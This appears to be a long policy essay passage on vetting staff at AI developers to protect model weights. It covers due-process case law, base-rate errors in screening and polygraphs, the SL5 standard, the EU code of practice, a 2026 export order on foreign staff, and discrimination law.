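The government argued that it needed secrecy to keep receiving information about subversion. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that when official action seriously injures someone and depends on disputed facts, that person must be able to see the evidence and have a chance to show that it is untrue. He thought this mattered even more for testimony than for documents, because witnesses may misremember or act from "malice, vindictiveness, intolerance, prejudice, or jealousy".

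Greene won on narrow grounds. The Court held that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods without letting them confront their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution would permit such a programme if either had explicitly authorised it.

### The hearing that followed

President Eisenhower supplied the missing authority in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which covers contractors' staff. An applicant who faces refusal gets a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits, and can reply, ask for a hearing and bring a lawyer to it. The applicant generally has the right to cross-examine anyone whose adverse statement they dispute.

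The government may, however, use a statement without producing its source if the head of a department certifies that the source is a confidential informant who gathers intelligence for the government, and that naming them would substantially harm the national interest. It may also use an important and apparently reliable statement from somebody who has died, is seriously ill or cannot appear for another reason that the department head accepts.

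The engineer's former manager is not an intelligence informant and is in good health, so if she denies copying the folder improperly and asks for a hearing, the government would ordinarily have to produce him, prove the allegation another way or drop it. A pledge of confidentiality can keep his name out of the file she requests, but it protects him much less if the government needs his testimony to win a disputed case. This limit is sensible because confidentiality helps investigators find the allegation, and they then have time to look for download logs or a second witness before anyone has to rely on his account.

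Defence contractors' staff now get hearings under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a directive whose current version includes the SEAD 4 guidelines. Such hearings have continued for decades, which is some evidence against the old fear that cross-examination would make the clearance system unworkable, but it does not show how many sources have said less because they might have to testify.

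The protection also depends on the applicant staying in the process. If the AI developer gives the classified work to someone else rather than wait, the engineer no longer needs a clearance, and under ODNI and OPM's standards the agency will generally stop its adjudication. She would then get no decision to appeal, and the remark about the folder could remain in her file.

An applicant who loses the hearing has little chance in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, had lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance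 and that, unless Congress provides otherwise, the agencies responsible for protecting secrets should judge who might disclose them.

The argument for *Egan* is that judges have no special skill in predicting betrayal and cannot see everything an agency knows. The argument against it is that an agency suffers little when it wrongly refuses somebody a clearance. After *Egan*, the hearing is usually the applicant's only real chance to correct a factual mistake, so it matters more that the statement of reasons is specific.

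### A secret file in Sweden

Greene at least knew what the charges were, but Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter, did not. In 1979 Leander lost a temporary job at a naval museum next to a naval base in Karlskrona after the authorities checked his name against a secret police register. They refused to tell him what the register contained.

In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that storing information about Leander in a police register and using it without letting him refute it interfered with his private life, but it found no violation. The court accepted that telling people about their entries could defeat the purpose of the check, and was satisfied with safeguards that did not involve Leander. Members of parliament sat on the police board that released information from the register, and independent officials could investigate complaints.

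The American order relies on the accused person to find mistakes, while the Swedish system relied on outsiders who could read the file. Outsiders can see whether officials followed the rules, but they may miss a false entry that the person it describes would often recognize. The Swedish safeguards failed in Leander's case. In 1997, after he had gained access to his file, the government acknowledged that there had been no grounds to treat him as a security risk and paid him compensation.

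An AI developer could combine the two approaches. If it cannot tell a candidate about an allegation without exposing the referee, someone outside the hiring team could read the notes, question the referee and look for independent evidence. That would be better than no review, but the reviewer might not think to ask whether the engineer's former employer had let her keep the folder.

### Why rare betrayal produces false alarms

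Greene's accusers may have been careless or malicious, but even honest and fairly accurate sources will accuse many innocent people if the conduct they are looking for is rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains this with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other physical responses while someone answers questions. An examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is lying.

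The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 people fail it, and 1,598 of them are loyal. If examiners make the test harder to fail, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and keep their access.

The same calculation works for any check. Let p be the proportion of staff who would betray the company, s the proportion of those people whom the check flags, and f the proportion of honest staff whom it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged people who really are a threat is:

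(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom would steal its model weights if they could, so p is 0.001. The first row below uses the error rates in the Council's example. The second uses those assumed for confidential references in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates. The third assumes a much better check than either.

| Check | Thieves flagged, out of 5 | Honest staff flagged, out of 4,995 | Flagged people who are thieves |
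|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.80, f = 0.16 | 4 | about 799 | 0.5% |
| s = 0.50, f = 0.05 | 2.5 on average | about 250 | 1% |
| s = 0.80, f = 0.01 | 4 | about 50 | 7% |

The referees in the second row are as accurate as those in the earlier example, but only about one in a hundred of their doubts is right, compared with one in eleven, because dishonest people are ten times rarer. A check that caught 4 of the 5 thieves could flag no more than 4 honest employees, or fewer than one in a thousand, if at least half the people it flagged were to be thieves.

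Nobody knows how many would-be thieves work at any AI developer. Even if there were 50 rather than 5, about 95% of the people flagged by the check in the first row would be honest. The National Research Council likewise found that the rarity of the conduct affected the result far more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold.

Weak signals can still be useful when a second check follows. In the third row, the check narrows 5,000 people to 54. Suppose the developer then examines their download logs, and this second check also catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, an average of about 3 thieves and 0.5 honest people remain flagged. Medical screening often works this way, with a cheap test followed by a more accurate one. The Council objected to polygraph screening partly because no such follow-up test existed. A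 developer investigating copied files is in a better position because copying can leave a record.

It also helps to start an investigation from a specific incident. The Council considered a moderately accurate test that catches half of the people who lie. If investigators already think a suspect has a 50% chance of guilt, a failed test raises it to 81%. If they give the same test to a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is guilty, a person who fails has only a 0.4% chance of guilt. Asking a former manager a general question about trustworthiness is like testing the whole workforce, whereas a colleague who was near a conference room in the week someone hid a recorder there can give evidence when investigators already have a suspect.

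### What the polygraph evidence supports

The Council's example favored the polygraph, because the Council expected job screening to be less accurate than the studies behind its estimates suggested. All 57 studies were about specific incidents, and most used mock crimes, in which participants had little to lose. The Council found only one study of actual job screening, and it was flawed. Someone who lies about taking a particular file knows that it is a lie, but a job applicant may not be sure whether a conversation years ago counts as revealing a secret.

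Polygraph results could also be wrong for two groups. People with training may be able to alter the responses the machine records, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to train its recruits. Truthful members of stigmatised groups may react as liars do because they expect not to be believed. If so, polygraph screening at an AI developer could miss a trained spy and flag an honest engineer who knows that colleagues suspect people from her country.

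The Council accepted that screening can have some use, because people who believe the polygraph works may confess or may not apply in the first place. But it warned that the same belief can lead an organisation to relax its other precautions, and it advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. SEAD 4 similarly forbids adverse action based solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph. The Energy Department, whose laboratories were the subject of the Council's study, later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

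The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using the polygraph to screen anyone, but it exempts government agencies. Before the Act, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered because they had wrongly failed a test, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). That estimate comes from a political debate, but a popular test could harm very large numbers of honest people, as calculated above. IT World Canada notes that staff of companies with government contracts often have to go through the government's screening, so an intelligence agency might give an AI engineer a polygraph test that her own employer could not lawfully give her.

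The Act has a few exceptions for private employers, and one could apply to stolen weights. A company investigating a specific loss, such as from theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the company reasonably suspects the employee and explains why in writing. It may not dismiss the employee over the result or a refusal without additional supporting evidence.

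## The SL5 standard and the European code of practice

An AI developer cannot give its staff security clearances just to protect its model weights, but it can build a similar private system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes one. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from leading AI developers. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, though neither necessarily endorses the whole text.

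The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft from March 2026, and no company has to follow it. It is meant to let developers reach the highest level of security by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets much lower requirements for vetting, but companies that sign it use it to show a regulator that they comply with the law.

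### Security levels and the attackers they should stop

SL5 (Security Level 5) is the top of a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop. Level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders, and Level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to one in which 1,000 experts, who are years ahead of publicly known methods, work for years with up to $1 billion.

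Vetting is much harder at SL5 than at SL3. An insider at SL3 might be a disgruntled engineer acting alone, whose last manager may have noticed their anger. At SL5, a state with years to prepare could send an applicant with a genuine degree, a good work record and referees who sincerely admire her. It could also avoid pre-hire checks by recruiting someone who already has access.

Developers are some way from this level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice below it and expects AI to automate much of AI research before any developer reaches it. Thiergart and colleagues also focus on the point when AI can do AI research, because a model with that ability would be worth more to a thief than one that only answers customers' questions.

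### Five sensitivity levels for staff

The standard ranks jobs on a separate scale of sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, so a company at Security Level 5 would still employ people at all five sensitivity levels. It would assign a level to every position and review it each year, or sooner if the duties changed significantly.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
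| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form, deeper checks | Stricter than SenL-2 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the candidate and referees | Stricter than SenL-3 | Two-person approval, giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, as at SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for guarding weights, restrictions after leaving |

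Everyone fills in the disclosure form, even at SenL-1. Thiergart and colleagues call it a "Private SF-86", after the long questionnaire for government clearance applicants. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private business may lawfully use.

The draft describes SenL-1 as ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 as custody of the weights. The full definitions are in a separate framework document, so assigning particular jobs to levels takes some inference. An accountant would be at SenL-1. A safety researcher who can question an unreleased model but cannot copy it would probably be at SenL-3. An infrastructure engineer who maintains the machines that run the model might be at SenL-4, if a colleague had to approve any action she took on the weights. The colleague who holds the encryption keys would be at SenL-5.

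A cleaner who works near the same machines could also be at SenL-1, because the standard controls where people go as well as what they can log in to. Protected models may be used only in "Red Zones", which are windowless areas with no wireless devices. A SenL-5 employee must constantly escort anyone below that level there, including the cleaner and the infrastructure engineer, and the company logs what the visitor does.

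Under the draft, companies rescreen staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The intervals are surprisingly close, given how much more damage a custodian could do than an accountant. Both are much shorter than the five-year interval at which cleared staff at defence contractors must update their questionnaires. A company with 5,000 employees, all at SenL-1, would rescreen about 3,300 people a year. If the checks wrongly flagged one honest person in a hundred, it would have to investigate about 33 innocent people a year.

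A company also rescreens anyone who moves to a job at a higher level, which addresses Martin and Mercer's concern that access grows after a single check at hiring. The other trigger for rescreening is a warning sign from continuous monitoring, which may also lead the company to suspend the person's access. The framework document sets the thresholds for these warnings.

In the two prosecutions, the limits on second jobs would have covered Linwei Ding's companies in China, and the duty to report foreign contacts would have covered the messages that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly exchanged with a Saudi royal. If Ding had been at SenL-4, he would also have had to tell Google about his trips to China. A dishonest employee could fail to declare a trip, but a login from abroad would then expose it.

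### Interviews and the two-person rule

A developer that interviews both the candidate and the referees can deal with an allegation it cannot openly repeat. If the interviewer asks every candidate whether they have kept any files from a former job, the engineer in the earlier example can explain the folder and produce the written permission without learning that her manager mentioned it.

The developer has to ask the question routinely, because asking only her would expose the manager. A thief could still lie, but the developer could compare her answer with any records the former employer was willing to share. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues does not prescribe such a question. It requires "verified" interviews about character and reliability, and leaves the rules for weighing the answers to the framework document.

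The draft supplements interviews with two-person rules. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues justify the second rule partly by the limits of private vetting. Under this rule, a thief who deceived every interviewer would still need an accomplice or a careless partner to approve the operation.

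Random pairing also makes it harder for two colluding custodians to share a shift. Suppose a company has 50 custodians, a foreign state has recruited two of them, and a randomly chosen pair is on duty each working day. The two recruits would be paired on one day in 1,225 on average, which gives them about an 18% chance of sharing a shift in a year of 250 working days. If custodians could choose their own partners, the recruits could arrange a shift together within a week. The standard reproduces official US guidance that organisations consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

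### A government partnership or a private process

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the vetting rule, gives developers two options. In a formal partnership, the government would investigate staff and decide whom to approve, and its reinvestigation rules would replace the 13- and 18-month intervals. Otherwise, a developer could run the SenL process itself, ideally with some information from the government. The later version omits the disclosure form and the interviews, and describes vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research".

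The main argument for the government route is that a company cannot search intelligence files. It could phone five referees and examine ten years of tax records without learning that an applicant's friend works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited", and the first open question in their draft is whether it can be sufficient. They think developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law. The task force also expects a government partnership to give the strongest assurance.

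Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include personnel security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, lists wider access to government vetting among the options for voluntary cooperation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. According to Just Security, it listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible forms of help.

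Screening could make hiring much harder. If the government applied its usual clearance rules, it would ordinarily consider only American citizens, and AI developers employ many researchers who are not citizens. Even for citizens, an investigation can take months, during which a competitor may make the candidate an offer. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens and for offices abroad as an unsolved problem.

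Officials would also gain a say in who may work at a private company, as they did when the Navy ended William Greene's career. Contractors' employees can now request a hearing if they are about to be denied a clearance. But that procedure protects people who need classified information, and a company's model weights are not ordinarily classified. If Congress created a new approval for access to weights, it would have to decide whether engineers who were denied it could see the reasons and question their accusers.

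A private process avoids some of these problems. A developer could start it without waiting for Congress, apply it to foreign staff and combine it with evidence that only the company has, such as download logs. In Ding's case, those logs would have been more useful than an intelligence file, because he had no reported contact with a foreign intelligence service when Google hired him.

The company that decides whether an engineer is trustworthy also wants to hire her quickly. It may be more lenient with a brilliant researcher who has other offers, and stricter with one whose name makes a manager uneasy. The SL5 standard contains a similar conflict for buildings, where the company's own security chief certifies that a Red Zone is secure. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. The question applies at least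 as strongly to people, because an outsider would find it harder to check someone's trustworthiness than the thickness of a wall.

The private route would intrude on staff's privacy, because a form modelled on the government's questionnaire could give an employer details of their finances, drug use and foreign contacts. An accountant who doesn't work with models would have to disclose as much as the person in charge of the weights. A shorter form at SenL-1 and SenL-2 would reduce this intrusion with little loss of security. The draft also names California and Illinois as states where the law might prevent companies from monitoring staff as it proposes.

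Either route would reduce openness. Researchers learn from colleagues at other companies and universities, many of them abroad, and those who must report foreign contacts may skip conversations at conferences to avoid the paperwork. Yet restricting conversation protects only part of what developers want to keep secret. RAND, in a report that extends the five security levels to research ideas, points out that such know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. SenL-5 staff would agree to restrictions that apply after they leave, but California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop someone from joining a competitor. A developer could still bind a custodian who moved to a rival there to secrecy, but could not easily prevent the move.

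The case for government help with vetting is strongest for the few people who can copy the weights. They are the most likely targets of a foreign state, and delays in vetting a few dozen custodians would not hold up the rest of the company. If the same process covered everyone who works with an unreleased model, the developer could lose many of its foreign researchers, including people who could never steal anything important. Vetted custodians should still work in pairs, because officials with security clearances have betrayed secrets.

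### What the European code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with insiders much more briefly. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code has four measures against insider threats. The first is background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model parameters (weights) or the systems that manage them.

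The phrase "might reasonably obtain" extends the measure beyond people who work with the weights every day. It would probably cover a security engineer who cannot open the files but could give herself permission. A contractor who only grades a model's answers would probably fall outside it, and so may someone who knows the training methods but has no way to access the weights.

Companies must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and use sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The code separately requires regular inspections of data centres and other sensitive workplaces for unauthorised people or devices. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room through this kind of search, though it is unclear whether the code's "sensitive working environments" include rooms where executives meet.

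The measure on background checks does not specify which records to search, how many referees to call or what result should disqualify someone. A developer could therefore satisfy it with a half-hour database search or a month of interviews. KnowBe4's check on its North Korean applicant might well have satisfied it, even though the records it turned up belonged to someone else.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places binding obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can follow the code to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

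The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the insider measures. Bertuzzi reported that Meta declined to sign. Meta has therefore not made the code's promise about background checks, although it may run them anyway.

Companies that signed the code have committed to checking everyone in a defined group, which goes further than the privacy notices described earlier. An applicant who would work with unreleased weights at Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore expect a background check, but still cannot tell whether it will include a reference check.

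### Published safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks from their models. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what one might contain if a company based it mainly on the European code. It is a template rather than evidence of any company's practice, and METR does not consider it state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

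The August 2025 version from METR includes measures against insiders who might gain access to unreleased weights, but exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a spy gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download, but it makes less sense for sabotage. An insider who secretly weakened the safety filter of a less capable but widely used model could still harm its users, and a company that took the exemption might not have vetted that person.

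California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require background checks, so a company could comply by describing its access controls and alarms. The company may also withhold details to protect its security.

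That allowance is reasonable for some parts of vetting. If a company published the exact warning signs its investigators look for, a foreign service could coach its recruits to avoid them. But a company could safely publish which jobs require a reference, who makes the final decision and whether a rejected candidate can answer an allegation.

### Who checks the checkers

A company's promise to vet staff is worth more if outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They then rated four ways of governing security at AI developers. The ratings cover security in general, not vetting specifically.

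| Approach | Who verifies | Consequence of failure | Level of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Government inspectors and auditors | Penalties or suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation to supply the federal government | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of certification | Medium to low |
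| Self-regulation with government help | No required verifier | No formal penalty | Low |

A company that adopted the SL5 standard on its own would be in the last row, however strict its interviews were. Mitch and colleagues rate enforced standards highest for security but also as the most burdensome for industry. They expect an industry scheme to have weaker rules, because companies could leave if the rules became too strict. However, companies that had helped write the rules might follow them more willingly.

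The European code is voluntary but has a public regulator behind it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission could ask a signatory for proof that it checked the staff who can access its model weights. Without a definition of a sufficient check, however, the Commission might learn only who passed, as a developer does from a staffing supplier's list.

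Inspectors could learn more by testing the process. Security companies already test computer networks by trying to break into them, and Mitch and colleagues include such tests, run by the government, in their strictest model. With the agreement of the company's leadership, an inspector could test hiring the same way, by sending in an applicant with a borrowed identity and two invented referees. If the applicant received an offer, the company would know that its recruiters had not confirmed the referees' identities. The test should also include an honest applicant with an unfounded allegation in her past, since a company that rejected both would not have shown that it could tell them apart.

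## The June 2026 export order and the vetting of foreign staff

The SL5 standard does not settle how a company should screen employees who are not American citizens. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using two of its models, although the government had not publicly accused any of them of wrongdoing. The order lasted less than three weeks. During that time, an engineer's immigration status mattered more to her access to the models than any reference from a former manager.

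### From the senators' letters to the order

On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Banks published the standard text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked how each company vets people with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many of those can access model weights. They also asked which roles, if any, the company considers too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold. A company that named such a role might be admitting to illegal discrimination, as explained below.

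As evidence of the threat, the senators cited Linwei Ding's conviction and an April 2025 report on espionage. A judge has since thrown out Ding's espionage convictions, but not his theft convictions. According to the report, China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and people with relatives or money in mainland China are easier to intimidate. The senators wanted answers in May, but none of the nine companies appears to have published a reply, and it is unclear how many sent one.

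In early June President Trump signed the memorandum on partnerships with AI companies mentioned earlier, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave agencies 120 days to form the partnerships, which "may include" help with vetting but need not. The deadline passed in early October, and there is no public sign that an agency has begun vetting a developer's staff. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an engineer who lost a job because of such vetting could not use it to demand the reasons.

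On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and kept it from wide release. Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards, had been released three days before the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered its own foreign employees.

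Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor. Neither concern was about the conduct of Anthropic's staff.

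Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It could identify its foreign employees more easily, because employers check each person's right to work. But no reference or background check could restore their access, because the order restricted people by status, not trustworthiness. It is unclear whether American employees could still use the models internally.

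On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, the foreign staff could therefore use the model Anthropic had thought too dangerous for wide release, but not the public version with more safeguards. This suggests that the government was not trying to decide how far to trust them. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

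### What the government has done since

Officials have not published a general rule on foreign staff at AI developers. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. In July he told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order. He said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). In an August letter, senators raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

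In October the government's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Its chair, Jay Clayton, called commercial and state espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, which does not mention a committee on vetting. CBS News's *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on foreign access to advanced chips, including rented computing power. The rule concerns data centres abroad, not employees at American developers.

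The idea of a wider ban persists. Before June, officials had considered barring foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. After the arrest at OpenAI, the advocacy group Humans First warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Its chair, Amy Kremer, argued in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy doesn't need to steal a model, because knowing what a company is working on and with whom is also valuable.

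### How showing someone a file can be an export

If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This rule could apply when a developer hires an engineer from abroad, on a work visa, to maintain the servers that hold its model weights.

The developer must first determine whether the rules control what a foreign employee will see. Model weights are a likely candidate. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. But the Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for weights never took full effect, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Lutnick avoided this question by naming Anthropic's two models in his letter.

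The developer then checks the engineer's status. She is a foreign person unless she is an American citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. She has only a work visa, so the rule covers her.

Next, the developer considers whether the engineer's work would reveal the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or merely being able to access it, is not necessarily a release. The engineer has clearly received something if she copies the weights, but if she only types questions into the finished model, she sees its answers and not its weights or code. The June order covered both kinds of access.

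Many lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department could go so far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress is considering a bill to let BIS regulate such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. These objections are strongest for people who only use a model, and much weaker for engineers who look after the weights.

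If the technology is controlled, the researcher's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country's rules apply. A researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The developer must submit a separate licence application for each of them, with a CV that officials examine for signs that the technology might go elsewhere. The developer must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide.

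A model's answers can raise the same problem even if the model itself is not under export controls. Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a chemical weapon, and the model gives a detailed and correct answer. The employee who ran the test may have received controlled information. Restricting access to the developer's documents would not have prevented this, because no document contained the information before the test.

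### What a technology control plan does

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign staff under these rules for decades, using technology control plans that set out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A plan for the engineer on a work visa might allow her into the server room, deny her the keys that decrypt the weights, and name the colleague who must approve any exception.

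Other companies log who opened which stored file, but an AI developer would have to change this part of the usual plan because a model can produce controlled information on demand. Just Security recommends that developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs would help the company detect misuse and report its own violations. They would also show security staff much of what a researcher was thinking about at work, so the plan should limit who can read them and for what purposes.

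The same article proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm that a person's access could do. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted parties. It would also examine the foreign ties of anyone who queries unreleased models or tests them for dangerous knowledge. The few people who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, based on the guidelines for security clearances. This resembles the tiers in the SL5 standard, except that employees such as accountants would not have to fill in the detailed questionnaire.

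A plan cannot remove every restriction based on nationality. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military technical data, have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Developers often cannot predict whether a model's answer will contain ITAR-controlled data. They may therefore have to keep Chinese employees who are foreign persons out of some weapons tests, though these employees could still work on the model in other ways.

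### Checking contacts instead of passports

Another part of the ITAR, section 126.18, offers an alternative to judging people by nationality. It covers foreign companies that already have American permission to hold military data, so a developer in California could borrow its method but not rely on it as a legal exemption. A foreign company can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

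The table compares three ways of deciding who may work with model weights, using four invented candidates. The ban in the second column follows the terms of the June order.

| Candidate | Ban on all foreign persons without a licence | Ban on Chinese nationals | Review of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizen on a work visa with no business abroad | Excluded | Allowed | Probably cleared |
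| Chinese citizen on a work visa who last visited in 2018 and has no money there | Excluded | Excluded | Probably cleared |
| Chinese citizen and US permanent resident who owns part of a company in Shenzhen | Allowed | Excluded | Questioned about the company |
| American citizen discussing a job with a foreign state fund | Allowed | Allowed | Questioned about the job |

A review of contacts covers things people have done, which they can explain and a company can often verify. The part-owner could show what the Shenzhen company makes or sell her share, but she could do nothing about having been born in China. Reference checks also work better for this kind of review, because a former manager may well know whether an engineer had a second job.

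A careless review can amount to a nationality test. If "continuing contact with nationals" of China includes phoning one's parents, nearly every Chinese employee will fail and hardly anyone else will. The company should give more weight to contacts that involve money, officials or secrecy than to ordinary family life. The review also depends heavily on honest answers, since an employer can search company registers but not private messages.

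Government help could fill that gap, but it would make vetting less fair. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and send the developer only a recommendation about someone's access. (It also proposes overriding some of California's rules on disclosing background reports.) The engineer would then be in much the same position as William Greene in 1953, unable to answer evidence she had not seen. Her employer could not answer it for her, because it would not have seen the evidence either.

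### What discrimination law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is one of two federal laws that limit how employers can vet foreign staff. It forbids discrimination by national origin, which covers birthplace and ancestry. It has an exception for jobs that are subject to a security requirement under a statute or executive order, if the person has not met that requirement. A developer can therefore keep someone without a clearance off classified work, but it cannot claim the exception for a security rule it wrote itself.

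The other law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, covers citizenship status in hiring and dismissal. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, who can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship soon after becoming eligible. An employer may treat people differently by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. People on work visas do not have this protection, but Title VII still covers them.

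These laws are mostly compatible with the export rules, which do not treat permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons. A company risks breaking these laws when it goes further than the export rules require, often because a simple ban seems safer.

A developer might ask applicants for jobs working with its weights, "In the past five years, have you worked for, advised or invested in an organisation owned or funded by a foreign government?" This should be lawful if the developer asks every applicant for the job and judges the answers by the same standard. An American who advised a Norwegian state fund has to answer yes, and a Chinese citizen who has only worked at American universities can answer no. To find out whether it needs a licence, the developer may also ask whether an applicant is a foreign person, but it should keep this separate from checking the right to work.

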